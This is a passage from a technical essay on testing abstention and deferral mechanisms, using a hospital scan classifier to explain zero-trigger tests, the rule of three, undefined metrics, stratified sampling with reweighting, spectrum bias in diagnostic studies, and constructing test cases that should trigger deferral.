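A case costs the same with the mechanism as without it unless the mechanism acts. Let r be the trigger rate, e the error rate the system would have had on the triggered cases, and q the fallback's error rate on those cases. As before, W is the cost of an error and H the cost of a handover. Without the mechanism, a triggered case costs e × W on average. With it, the case costs H + q × W. The average saving over all cases is therefore

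value per case = r × (e × W − H − q × W).

In a month of real use the classifier defers on 2% of scans and would have got 40% of them wrong. The radiologist is always right, so q is zero:

0.02 × (0.40 × 10 − 1) = 0.02 × (4 − 1) = 0.06 units per scan.

On 100,000 scans, that comes to 6,000 units a month. This matches the difference in total loss between answering every scan (2,640 × 10 = 26,400 units) and answering 98,000 while deferring 2,000 (1,840 × 10 + 2,000 = 20,400 units).

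In the test, r was 0 out of 1,000. To estimate e, the tester would divide the errors among the deferred scans by the number of deferred scans, which gives 0 ÷ 0, and q has the same problem. Multiplying by r = 0 makes the formula appear to be zero. Zero is correct for these scans, because the 19 errors cost 190 units with or without the mechanism, but as an estimate for real use it is off by 6,000 units a month.

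The test can't show whether the mechanism helps. If the classifier had been wrong on only 5% of the scans it defers, the bracket would be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the mechanism would lose the group 1,000 units a month. Knowing the live trigger rate still leaves a wide range of possible values. At a rate of 2%, with a radiologist who is always right, the value could be anywhere from a loss of 2,000 units, if no deferral was necessary, to a gain of 18,000, if every deferral was. Only the classifier's forced answers and the true labels for the deferred scans can narrow that range.

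### The rule of three

A zero can still limit the trigger rate if the cases are a random sample. Suppose the mechanism acts on a share r of cases. The probability that n independent random cases produce no trigger is (1 − r) to the power of n. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero is the one at which this probability equals 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

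For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which leaves

r ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no trigger in 1,000 random cases can say with 95% confidence that the trigger rate is at most about 0.3%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one trigger in more than 95% of such samples. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without a complication. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

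For the hospital, the rule gives a limit of 0.3%, but the actual rate is 2%, almost seven times higher. The limit is too low because the scans were not a random sample. It holds for scans on which two experts agree, and the classifier's real workload includes many others. A bigger test of the same kind would be even more misleading, because 10,000 filtered scans without a deferral would give a limit of 0.03%.

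The rule is more useful here in reverse. Dividing 3 by the expected trigger rate gives the number of random cases that should produce at least one trigger 95% of the time. At 2% that is 150 cases, so finding no triggers in the hospital's 1,000 cases suggests that something is wrong with the test or the system. If the mechanism should act on one case in a thousand, a team needs about 3,000 random cases before finding no triggers is suspicious.

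Putting the 0.3% into the value formula, with the bracket at 3, gives 900 units a month. This is a generous estimate of the mechanism's benefit, because it assumes the highest trigger rate the sample allows. The upper limit is cautious only for planning the radiologists' workload. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. Starting from supposed ignorance also works poorly, because two standard ways of expressing it mathematically give average estimates of 0.10% and 0.05% after 1,000 cases without a trigger, and the first doubles the mechanism's estimated value. The hospital group needs neither estimate, because it can count deferrals on last month's unfiltered scans.

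*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such limits also compounds their pessimism, so the product of 95% limits on two different rates is no longer a 95% limit.

Zero abstentions is a much more informative result when the tester knows that the cases called for abstention. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* tested a classifier that should abstain when a clinical note lacks evidence for the order of a diagnosis and a treatment. A language model edited 81 notes to remove that evidence without leaving a trace. The classifier abstained on none of them, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. By the rule of three, its abstention rate on such notes is at most about 4%. In 44 of the notes, indirect wording still hinted at the order, so a strict tester would count only the other 37, which raises the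 limit to about 8%. Those 37 notes are still better evidence about an abstention mechanism than the hospital's 1,000 scans.

### Measures that become 0 ÷ 0

The usual measures behave very differently when nothing triggers the mechanism:

| Measure | Month of real use | Test of 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98,000 ÷ 100,000 = 98% | 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 100% |
| Selective risk | 1,840 ÷ 98,000 = 1.9% | 19 ÷ 1,000 = 1.9% |
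| Share of would-be errors deferred | 800 ÷ 2,640 = 30% | 0 ÷ 19 = 0% |
| Share of would-be correct answers deferred | 1,200 ÷ 97,360 = 1.2% | 0 ÷ 981 = 0% |
| Share of deferrals that were justified | 800 ÷ 2,000 = 40% | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Radiologist's error rate on deferred scans | 0 ÷ 2,000 = 0% | 0 ÷ 0 |

The test gives no value for the last two measures, the ones that describe how well deferral works. The share of correct answers deferred is 0%, which looks like a perfect score, but a switched-off mechanism would also score 0%.

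Evaluation software must report something when a metric comes out as 0 ÷ 0, and a bad choice can hide the problem. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that judges whether two tiny membrane bubbles are still connected and abstains when the evidence is ambiguous. If the system answers no cases, they set its selective risk to 0. That is the best possible score, so a system that answers nothing ties with one that answers everything correctly. This convention is very unlikely to have affected their results, because they chose thresholds that make the system answer about 80% or 90% of cases. But a script that searches for the threshold with the lowest selective risk would select the one that withholds every answer. Their measure of abstention quality is the share of abstentions that fall on truly ambiguous cases, so it would be 0 ÷ 0 in the hospital's test, which had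 no abstentions.

Other papers handle the empty case more carefully. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* describes selective risk as undefined for a system that always abstains, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines it only at thresholds where the system answers at least one case. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes an upper limit on selective risk by dividing by coverage, but substitutes a fixed minimum when coverage is lower, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. This works as long as coverage meets the minimum. If the minimum is 20% but the system answers only 2% of cases and gets half of those wrong, its errors make up 1% of all cases. Dividing by 20% instead of 2% then gives a selective risk of 5% instead of 50%, before any allowance for sampling error.

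A default value can also make a system look worse than it is. The clinical-notes study measured how much of the supporting text each system had located, and all four configurations scored 0.000. The script searched for the reference passages word for word, but a language model had paraphrased the notes after the passages were recorded. The script therefore found none of the passages in any of the 1,000 notes and returned its default of 0.0, whatever the systems had located. With new reference passages for 482 notes, the language model in the study scored 0.750.

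Very small denominators cause a milder form of the same problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting an error rate based on fewer than 50 answered cases, and the same caution makes sense for rates based on abstentions. Even after 50 deferrals without a fault, the true fault rate could still be about 6%. Printing the counts beside every rate, including "0 of 0", lets readers notice both problems.

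### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Engineers who verify chip designs have long dealt with rules that pass because nothing tests them. They write a rule such as "every request is eventually followed by a grant", and a program checks whether a model of the design can ever break it. A design that never sends a request satisfies this rule vacuously, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* explains. A rule of the form "if A, then B" fails only when A happens without B, so it can't fail if A never happens.

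Beer and colleagues reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule, or the assumptions about the surroundings. This is a summary of working experience, not a controlled count. Ben-David and Kupferman later noted in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users value many vacuity results highly but regard some as meaningless.

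The hospital's rule is "if the score is below 0.90, the scan goes to the radiologist". All 1,000 test scans satisfy it vacuously, because none of them scored below 0.90. In hardware verification, a vacuous pass means that a rule's condition can never occur in the model, because the verification program covers every behaviour the model allows. The hospital's test covered only 1,000 scans, and in real use 2,000 scans a month score below 0.90. A vacuous pass in a test is therefore no reason to call the rule redundant.

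As a remedy, Beer and colleagues also proposed generating an "interesting witness" for each rule that passes, which is an example run in which the rule holds and the request occurs. The hospital's equivalent would be one logged scan that scored below 0.90, with a record of its arrival at the radiologist's desk, which would prove that the connection can work.

### How many triggers a reliability claim needs

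The group needs far more than one trigger to claim that the connection works nearly every time. Suppose it wants to claim that at least 99% of deferrals work, meaning that the system withholds its answer and the scan reaches the radiologist. If exactly 99% worked, the probability of n correct deferrals in a row would be 0.99 to the power of n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. After 299 deferrals without a failure, the group can therefore claim at least 99% reliability per trigger at 95% confidence. The rule of three gives nearly the same number, 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300.

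| Reliability per trigger | Triggers needed, with no failure | Random scans needed at a 2% trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | about 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | about 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 150,000 |

Showing 99% reliability requires 299 triggers if none fail, or 473 if one fails. The hospital's test had no triggers, so it supports no reliability figure.

This hospital can feasibly test the 99% claim because it handles about 15,000 scans in four or five days, and checking that a scan arrived requires only the logs, not medical labels. The claim covers only whether deferred scans arrive. It doesn't establish that the deferrals were worth making, and it leaves out low-scoring scans that the classifier answered anyway. To cover those, the tester has to select 299 scans with scores below 0.90, rather than selecting from the list of deferrals, and check that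 each one led to a deferral.

The triggers also have to be separate pieces of evidence. In the clinical-notes study, a language model abstained on all 1,000 notes in one set of controls, but a fault in the procedure had replaced every note with the same short text. The study therefore counts the set as a single input and gives no confidence interval for it. Similarly, 299 deferred scans from one broken scanner would be weak evidence about deferrals from other clinics.

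The variety of test cases matters as much as their number. The classifier that abstained on none of the 81 silently edited notes had abstained on 297 of 300 notes in which wording or a placeholder indicated that information was missing. A tester who saw only the result for those 300 notes would have expected the classifier to abstain on almost any note without evidence.

### "The system makes few errors, so it doesn't need the mechanism"

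A developer may accept all of this and reply that 19 errors in 1,000 is good enough. The reply has some force, because a low error rate puts a ceiling on what any such mechanism can save. The best conceivable one would defer every error and nothing else, saving W − H each time:

value per case ≤ error rate × (W − H).

If the classifier erred on one scan in 10,000, the ceiling would be 0.0001 × 9 × 100,000 = 90 units a month. Maintaining the mechanism could easily cost more than that, in which case the developer would be right to drop it.

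At the test's error rate, the ceiling is 0.019 × 9 × 100,000 = 17,100 units a month. So the defence fails even on the developer's own figures, unless nobody can tell in advance which scans the classifier will get wrong. That was roughly true of the scans in the test, since all of them came from the two bands where answering has a lower expected loss than handing over. If the hospital received only such scans, it could do without deferral, but real use also includes the lowest band.

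The defence therefore requires a random sample of real cases, larger than people tend to expect. Finding no errors in 1,000 random scans would still be consistent with an error rate of 0.3%, which gives a ceiling of 2,700 units a month. The defence also requires an agreed cost of error. If a missed tumour costs 1,000 units instead of 10, an error rate of one in 10,000 gives a ceiling of almost 10,000 units a month.

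Error rates from live operation can mislead too. After a year of real use, the error rate would be as low as 1.9% only while the mechanism holds back the worst scans, so that figure wouldn't justify switching the mechanism off.

### "An unused safeguard does no harm"

If a mechanism never acts in real use, r is zero and the mechanism has no value, positive or negative. The only downside to keeping it is then the upkeep, provided nobody relies on it. But a mechanism that never acts in a filtered test may still act in real use, and people usually rely on a documented safeguard.

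Relying on a deferral mechanism can do harm even if the mechanism never triggers. Suppose technicians used to pick out the 2,000 doubtful scans a month and send them straight to the radiologist. The hospital group ends this routine because it expects the classifier to defer those scans. If the rejector is disconnected, the classifier answers all 2,000 and gets 800 wrong. The group loses 8,000 units through errors and saves 2,000 on handovers. This leaves it 6,000 units a month worse off than before, the same amount a working mechanism would have been worth.

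If the mechanism ever triggers in real use, it will do so for the first time on a doubtful case, through code that nobody has run. Error-handling code in ordinary software is in a similar position, and there is good evidence on how it fails. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, examined 198 randomly sampled, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of them, all or most users lost normal access. Of these catastrophic failures, 92% came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had already signalled.

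Simple testing could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35% of the failures, the handler was empty or only wrote to the log, shut down the whole cluster in response to too broad a class of errors, or contained a comment such as "TODO" instead of code. One handler of this last kind left jobs hanging after a rare restart, and a user had to log in to about 4,000 machines to clean up. In another 23%, the logic was so wrong that any test that ran every line of the handler would have exposed it. A further 34% involved more complex bugs that a single run might well have missed.

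These percentages describe failures that users reported. Users had no failures to report when handlers worked, so the study doesn't give the probability that an untested handler will fail, let alone an untested deferral mechanism. HBase, one of the five systems, also accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic cases. But the finding that applies to deferral doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The faults survived extensive testing, including tests that injected random errors, because the tests never reached the handlers under the right conditions. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the handler and constructing an input that forces it to run.

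## Drawing low-confidence cases from real use

About 2,000 real scans score below 0.90 every month, so the hospital group doesn't have to construct inputs that make its classifier defer. Dropping the expert-agreement filter would bring these scans back into the test, but a random sample of 1,200 scans would contain only about 24 low-scoring ones. The group can instead oversample low-scoring scans to build an *enriched test set*, which has a larger share of uncertain cases than real use has. It then records the proportions and corrects for them when it calculates the results.

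### Preparing the sample

Before anyone looks at a scan, the tester writes down the threshold, the penalties and the expected action in each score range. For the hospital, the threshold is 0.90, and the penalties are 10 units for an error and 1 for a handover. The system is expected to defer below the threshold and answer at or above it. The tester also has to decide in advance how to count an answer on a scan that nobody can read. The hospital group counts it as an error, because nothing in the scan supports the answer. All these choices would be easy to adjust later to improve the result, so the tester should date the plan and have someone outside the team keep a copy.

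The tester then takes every scan from a period fixed in advance, here one month, including the blurred and incomplete ones. The system scores all 100,000 scans and logs the answer it would give for each if it could not defer. This takes computing time but no labels.

Next, the tester sorts the scans into bands by confidence score. The threshold has to be a boundary between two bands, and equal-sized bands don't guarantee that. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts language-model answers into equal-sized bands by the confidence of a second model that grades them. Five equal bands would combine the hospital's 2,000 low-scoring scans with the 18,000 from the middle band, giving an error rate of 11.2%, which is wrong for both groups.

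A random number generator now picks 400 scans from each band. Within a band, every scan has the same *inclusion probability*, the known chance that a case from real use enters the test set. This probability is 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% in the lowest band and 400 ÷ 80,000 = 0.5% in the highest.

Labellers judge each scan without knowing its score, its band or the classifier's answer. A labeller who sees the answer may tend to accept it, which would hide errors. The tester should also shuffle the three bands together, since a batch of only low-scoring scans would prompt labellers to look for problems. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) compared coronavirus antibody tests under similar rules in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. The laboratory staff who ran the later tests did not know which earlier test had come back positive or any of the measured values.

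Blinding was less certain in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of scans that look for narrowed heart arteries. Some of the people reading the scans may already have known the result of the invasive test used as the reference. Excluding the 51 patients who had the invasive test first gave similar results. A tester who discovers that reference answers have leaked can likewise repeat the analysis without the affected cases.

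Labeling the deferred scans again is useful even though the hospital already has a radiologist's reading of each one, because the radiologist knew that the classifier had been unsure. Nobody has read the other 98,000 scans, so a test that relied on existing readings would contain only deferrals.

Labellers also need a "not determinable" option, and scans with that label stay in the test set, unlike in Wu's evaluation. When two labellers disagree, a third reads the scan under the same conditions, and all three labels are recorded. Dropping the scan would bring back the expert-agreement filter.

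### Reweighting to the real mix

Suppose the labels show 160 errors in the lowest band, 32 in the middle and 2 in the highest:

| Confidence score | Scans in the month | Scans drawn | Errors found | Scans each one stands for | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 2,000 | 400 | 160 | 5 | 800 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 18,000 | 400 | 32 | 45 | 1,440 |
| Above 0.99 | 80,000 | 400 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
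| All | 100,000 | 1,200 | 194 | | 2,640 |

The raw error rate is 194 ÷ 1,200, or 16.2%. This is far above the rate in real use, because a third of the sample comes from a band that holds 2% of the month's scans. To correct for that, the tester divides each error by the inclusion probability of its scan:

estimated error rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (zᵢ ÷ πᵢ)

N is the number of cases in the month, and the sum runs over the labelled cases. For case i, zᵢ is 1 if the forced answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the inclusion probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) apply it to image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. The estimator is right on average because a scan with a 20% inclusion probability enters one sample in five and counts five times when it does.

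For the hospital, the estimate without deferral is

(160 × 5 + 32 × 45 + 2 × 200) ÷ 100,000 = 2,640 ÷ 100,000 = 2.64%.

With deferral, the classifier answers only the upper two bands, so its selective risk is

(32 × 45 + 2 × 200) ÷ 98,000 = 1,840 ÷ 98,000 = 1.88%.

The invented counts match the month's true rates exactly. Estimates from a real sample would differ from them slightly, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.7 percentage points for each rate.

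The extra labels in the lowest band make its error rate much more precise. With 400 scans, the margin on the 40% error rate is about ±5 points, compared with about ±20 for the 24 scans in a random sample. The random sample would probably still show that deferring is the better choice, because even a rate of 20% is above the 10% bar. But it would put the monthly saving between 2,000 and 10,000 units, compared with 5,000 to 7,000 for the enriched sample. If the true rate in the band were 15%, the random sample's margin would be about ±14 points, too wide to tell whether the classifier should defer there.

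### Errors above the threshold

Some labels should go to scans above the threshold, because 1,840 of the month's 2,640 errors, or 70%, are on scans that the classifier answers. A sample from the lowest band alone would show how many errors deferral catches but not how many it misses. The other scans would have no chance of being sampled, and weighting can't correct for that. Withheld answers must likewise have a nonzero chance of being observed, a condition that Choe and colleagues call *positivity*.

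The estimate is also least certain in the highest band. Each error found there represents 200, so finding three instead of two would raise the overall estimate from 2.64% to 2.84%. Two errors in 400 scans are compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, or roughly 50 to 1,400 errors a month. Eight errors in 1,600 scans would narrow the range to between 0.2% and 1%.

Wrong labels do the most damage here too. If labellers mislabel one scan in 200, they will create about two false errors among the 400 scans, as many as the true ones. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) attributes its method's one clear failure, on a set of film-review sentences, to wrong labels. Among the 45 sentences where the model had given the recorded label an extremely low probability, 75% of the labels were wrong. With a looser cut-off, 67% of 136 labels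 were wrong.

Removing all 136 sentences solved the problem in that experiment, but doing the same in a test of abstention would discard the cases the test needs most. About 45 of the sentences had correct labels, so the model was confident and wrong about them. The tester should have the labels checked instead. Checking only the apparent errors can only lower the error rate, so the checker should also receive a random set of apparently correct cases, without being told which cases the model appeared to get wrong.

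A confidence band can also hide a group of cases with its own error rate. In the earlier example, the classifier got 200 of the new scanner's 500 middle-band scans wrong. A draw of 400 from that band would include about 11 scans from the new scanner, with four or five errors among them. If the tester instead draws 100 of those 500 scans as a separate group, the sample should contain about 40 errors, enough to estimate that the error rate is between 30% and 50%. Each sampled scan from the new scanner then gets a weight of 5, and those from the rest of the band get their own weight. The same approach works for any group the tester has reason to worry about, such as scans from a clinic that joined recently.

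### Own score, second model or disagreement

Dividing cases by the system's own score suits a test of abstention, because it shows directly what happens on each side of the threshold. How to share out the labels depends on what the tester wants to know. For 1,200 labels in the scan example, the main choices compare as follows:

| How the tester shares out the labels | Scans from the lowest band | Margin on that band's error rate | Margin on the overall error rate |
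|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 24 | ±20 points | ±0.91 points |
| In proportion to band size | 24 | ±20 points | ±0.84 points |
| Equally | 400 | ±5 points | ±0.74 points |
| By band size × spread of errors (Neyman allocation) | 102 | ±10 points | ±0.65 points |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but the tester has to know beforehand how much the errors vary within each band. Sampling the same number of cases from each band loses little overall precision here and gives a much more precise estimate for the band where the mechanism acts.

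Fogliato and colleagues, who wanted only the overall accuracy, recommend labeling cases from each band in proportion to its size. They tried several designs on a large set of image-classification tasks. Bands based on a stronger second model's confidence generally worked better than bands based on the tested model's own. The squared error of the estimate was about ten times lower than with random sampling on some tasks and no lower on others. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling because the confidence scores poorly predicted where errors would vary. On one dataset, it assigned too few labels to the most confident band, although results in that band varied considerably. A tester who uses the scores to decide where to look for errors can therefore miss those made with high confidence.

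A second model is useful because it can have low confidence on cases where the first has high confidence. Using a model to choose which cases to label is called *active testing*. Berrada and colleagues chose cases with a language model, often smaller than the one under test, and typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A plain average over the chosen cases would be biased, so they weight each case according to its chance of selection.

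Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that such weights can backfire when models answer in free text. Adapted versions of the earlier method did no better than random sampling. The problem arises when the second model is confident about a case that the tested model gets wrong. Suppose a scan has an inclusion probability of 1 in 10,000 because the second model is confident about it. If the scan is sampled and the classifier has misread it, that one error counts as 10,000 errors and adds 10 percentage points to the month's estimated error rate.

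Their alternative is to sample from groups, as in the scan example. The second model answers each question ten times, and the spread of meanings among its answers decides the question's group. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest fall into four. Labels go to each group in proportion to

group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. When p is close to 1, the square root almost disappears, and without the added 0.75 the easy group would get hardly any labels. Across four benchmarks, this design needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. The saving is modest, and it applies to the overall error rate, not to the error rate among low-scoring cases.

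A second model helps most in testing abstention when it is used inside the highest confidence band. Suppose another classifier disagrees with the hospital's on 2,000 of the 80,000 scans there, and those 2,000 include 300 of the band's 400 errors. Drawing 200 scans from the disagreements and 200 from the rest should yield about 30 confident errors, compared with two from an ordinary draw of 400. That is enough for the tester to look for a common cause. The tester still needs to label some of the 78,000 scans on which the models agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

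Disagreement between human annotators is harder to use, because every case must be labeled at least twice before the tester can choose any. It suits archives that already hold several readings of each case. It also finds the cases that are hard for people, which may not be the ones that are hard for the system. Two radiologists could agree on every scan from the new scanner while the classifier gets 40% of them wrong. With such an archive, the tester can draw from both the agreed and the disputed cases and weight them as before.

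Datasets more often use annotator agreement as a filter. One test set in Berrada and colleagues' study contains only the sentences on which all 16 annotators agreed, about 2,200 of the 4,800 in a collection of financial news. This filter is reasonable for comparing sampling methods, where clean labels help, but a developer who tested an abstention mechanism on the same sentences would repeat the hospital's original mistake.

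### How a sample of real cases becomes misleading

A tester can follow most of this procedure and still publish a misleading number, sometimes without meaning to. The direction of the error is usually predictable:

| Practice | Effect on the reported result | Scan example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping "not determinable" cases after labelling | Error rate and benefit of deferral too low | 29% errors in the lowest band, not 40% |
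| Replacing hard cases with easier ones | The same, but the sample size looks right | 29% errors, still out of 400 scans |
| Showing labellers the system's answer | Error rate probably too low | Depends on the labellers |
| Tuning the threshold on the test cases | Benefit of deferral too high | An apparent saving that is really a loss |
| Quoting the enriched rate as the real one | Error rate and benefit of deferral too high | 16.2% errors, not 2.64% |
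| Quoting the real rate as if it held for doubtful cases | Error rate too low | 1.88% errors, not 40% |

The first two rows assume that 60 of the 160 errors in the lowest band were answers on unreadable scans. Without those scans, 100 errors remain among 340 scans, or 29%, and the estimated monthly saving from deferral falls from 6,000 units to 3,300. Dropping hard cases makes the classifier look better and the safeguard look less useful, which would suit a developer who wants to remove the safeguard. Replacing hard cases is harder to detect than dropping them because the final count is still 400. The tester can detect it by checking the labelled scans against the list that the random number generator picked, provided the tester saved that list before labelling began. Replacing easy cases with hard ones has the opposite effect.

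Tuning is easier to do by accident. In the middle band, the average loss is 0.8 units for an answer and 1 for a handover, so the classifier should answer. But a sample of 400 scans from that band has about a 6% chance of showing an error rate above 10%. If the sample contains 44 errors, raising the threshold to 0.99 seems to reduce the loss by 0.1 units per scan in the band. It would actually increase the loss by 0.2 units on each of 18,000 scans, or 3,600 units a month. A tester who tries many thresholds is more likely to be misled by chance. Testers usually guard against this by choosing the threshold on one month's scans and testing it on another's. Wu set the threshold by hand rather than fitting it, which avoids the bias but leaves open whether a different value would work better.

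Quoting the enriched figures exaggerates the safeguard more than any other practice in the table. In the enriched sample, deferral reduces the error rate from 16.2% to 4.3% (34 ÷ 800), and a vendor could truthfully report that the safeguard withholds 160 of the 194 errors in the test, or 82%. In real use, the error rate falls from 2.64% to 1.88%, and the safeguard withholds 30% of the errors. Quoting the real-use rate of 1.88% is just as misleading when a clinic asks how the classifier does on difficult scans.

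### Borderline patients and spectrum bias

Medical researchers use the term *spectrum bias* when a test looks better than it is because its evaluation included only clear-cut patients. Einhauser and colleagues, who credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with describing it in 1978, measured its size for antibody tests in a sample of 4,185 residents of a German district.

The study used an enriched sample much like the hospital's, with 430 people who had tested positive on at least one of three antibody tests and 426 who had only negative results, matched by age and sex. The reference was a laboratory measurement of how well each person's blood blocked the virus. Weights based on each person's probability of inclusion restored the mix of the full 4,185, with each person in the negative group representing about nine people.

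To show the effect of leaving out unclear cases, Einhauser and colleagues then removed the 241 people with intermediate blocking values and ran the analysis again. One test's sensitivity, the share of positive cases it detected, rose from 85.3% to 95.9%, and another's rose from 93.9% to 100%, although the tests hadn't changed. Specificity, the share of negative cases correctly identified, hardly moved. The trimmed results closely resembled the manufacturers' own figures. The researchers had fixed the exclusion rule beforehand and ran it only once, so they did not pick the cut-offs to get a dramatic result.

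The effect can be much larger. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in studies of patients without them. Accuracy here is presumably the diagnostic odds ratio, because a percentage can't differ that much between two reasonably good tests. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the condition divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a ratio of 9 ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = 81. A fourteenth of that corresponds to a test with about 71% for both.

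Spectrum bias doesn't appear in every comparison. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a tuberculosis test, some of which included controls not suspected of having the disease, who should be easy to classify. Excluding those studies made no material difference, and the remaining five had a pooled sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Easy controls mainly affect specificity, which had little room to improve. The odds ratio from the five studies also had a 95% interval from 69 to 1,130, so the analysis could have missed a sizeable effect.

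### Inconclusive results

In medicine, scans that nobody can interpret also correspond directly to abstentions. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 heart vessels were not evaluable. Accuracy was 87% without them and 66% with them. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that were correct, fell from 56% to 27%. The negative predictive value stayed at 95%, which suggests that the study counted every unreadable vessel as diseased. If so, the figures imply that only about eight of the 78 were diseased.

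Counting every unreadable result as positive can make a test look nearly useless. In *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography*, 84 of 100 patients had at least one unreadable artery segment. When those segments counted as possible disease, the scan missed no patient with disease but cleared only 8 of the 70 without it. *Utility of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography*, a meta-analysis, reports a smaller difference, with a positive predictive value of 56% for readable segments alone and 46% when unreadable ones counted as diseased. Those two figures come from different sets of studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gap.

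Whether including unreadable results lowers the accuracy estimate depends on the method. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans and treated unreadable patients as missing data. Its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were close to those from leaving these patients out. A stricter method, *intent to diagnose*, gave lower estimates because it counts an unreadable result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. The choice of method depends on the decision being made. A doctor with a readable scan needs to know how accurate readable scans are, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the scanner needs that figure and a separate one for how many patients will leave without an answer.

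A complete count of cases lets readers decide for themselves which exclusions to treat as failures. *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography* started with 412 examinations and excluded 76: 28 for earlier bypass surgery, 21 for extensive stents, 24 because the scan didn't cover the arteries completely, and 3 for missing data. Of the remaining 336, 320 went into the main analysis. The other 16 were unreadable throughout, and the study kept them as failures for additional analyses. A reader who regards incomplete coverage as a failure of the scan can add those 24 examinations back, which raises the failure rate from 5% (16 of 336) to 11% (40 of 360).

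## Building cases that should trigger the mechanism

The hospital group gets 2,000 low-scoring scans every month, so it can sample them. Sampling is too slow for a detector fault that blacks out part of the image on one scan in 100,000. The group would see about one such scan a month, and collecting the 299 triggers it needs for a 99% reliability claim would take about 25 years. Some cases are too dangerous to wait for, such as an agent that can't tell which of two databases a user wants deleted. Others haven't happened yet, because the product is unreleased or the new scanner hasn't arrived.

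A tester can instead build cases that should trigger the mechanism. For the detector fault, the group copies 300 ordinary scans and blacks out a strip on each copy, across the area a radiologist would need to see. Suppose the classifier defers on 240 of the damaged copies and on 6 of the originals. The 240 deferrals show that the mechanism can act on this fault, and the group can check in the logs whether all 240 reached the radiologist.

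### Ways to build an occasion

The simplest method is to remove information the system needs to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The question can't be answered because the owner doesn't state the dog's weight.

Adding a false premise to a question takes even less editing. Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so a question about the year of her third has no correct answer. Changing "third" to "second" makes it answerable.

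To create conflicting evidence, the tester changes one of two sources that should agree. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One task is to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent should stop and report the conflict.

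The blacked-out scans are an example of corrupted input. Blur, missing pages and garbled text also work, and the tester can control the amount of damage. It is worth testing several levels, because deferrals should become more frequent as the damage gets worse. If they don't, the confidence score isn't responding to image quality.

Cases from outside the intended domain need no editing. If the hospital's classifier was trained only on scans of adults, the tester can give it scans of children. A photograph of a bicycle would also be outside the domain, but deferring on it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a child's scan.

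Tests of agents also need tasks in which the agent should ask before acting. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a payroll agent told to give Sarah a bonus. The user hasn't said which Sarah, how much or why, and the payroll tool requires all three.

A case built to trigger the mechanism may not actually call for abstention or deferral, so people should check its label as they would for a real case. The system may also guess the right answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asks language models about web pages written after their training data ended. Without access to those pages, GPT-OSS 120B still got 19.8% of these "unanswerable" questions right.

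### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

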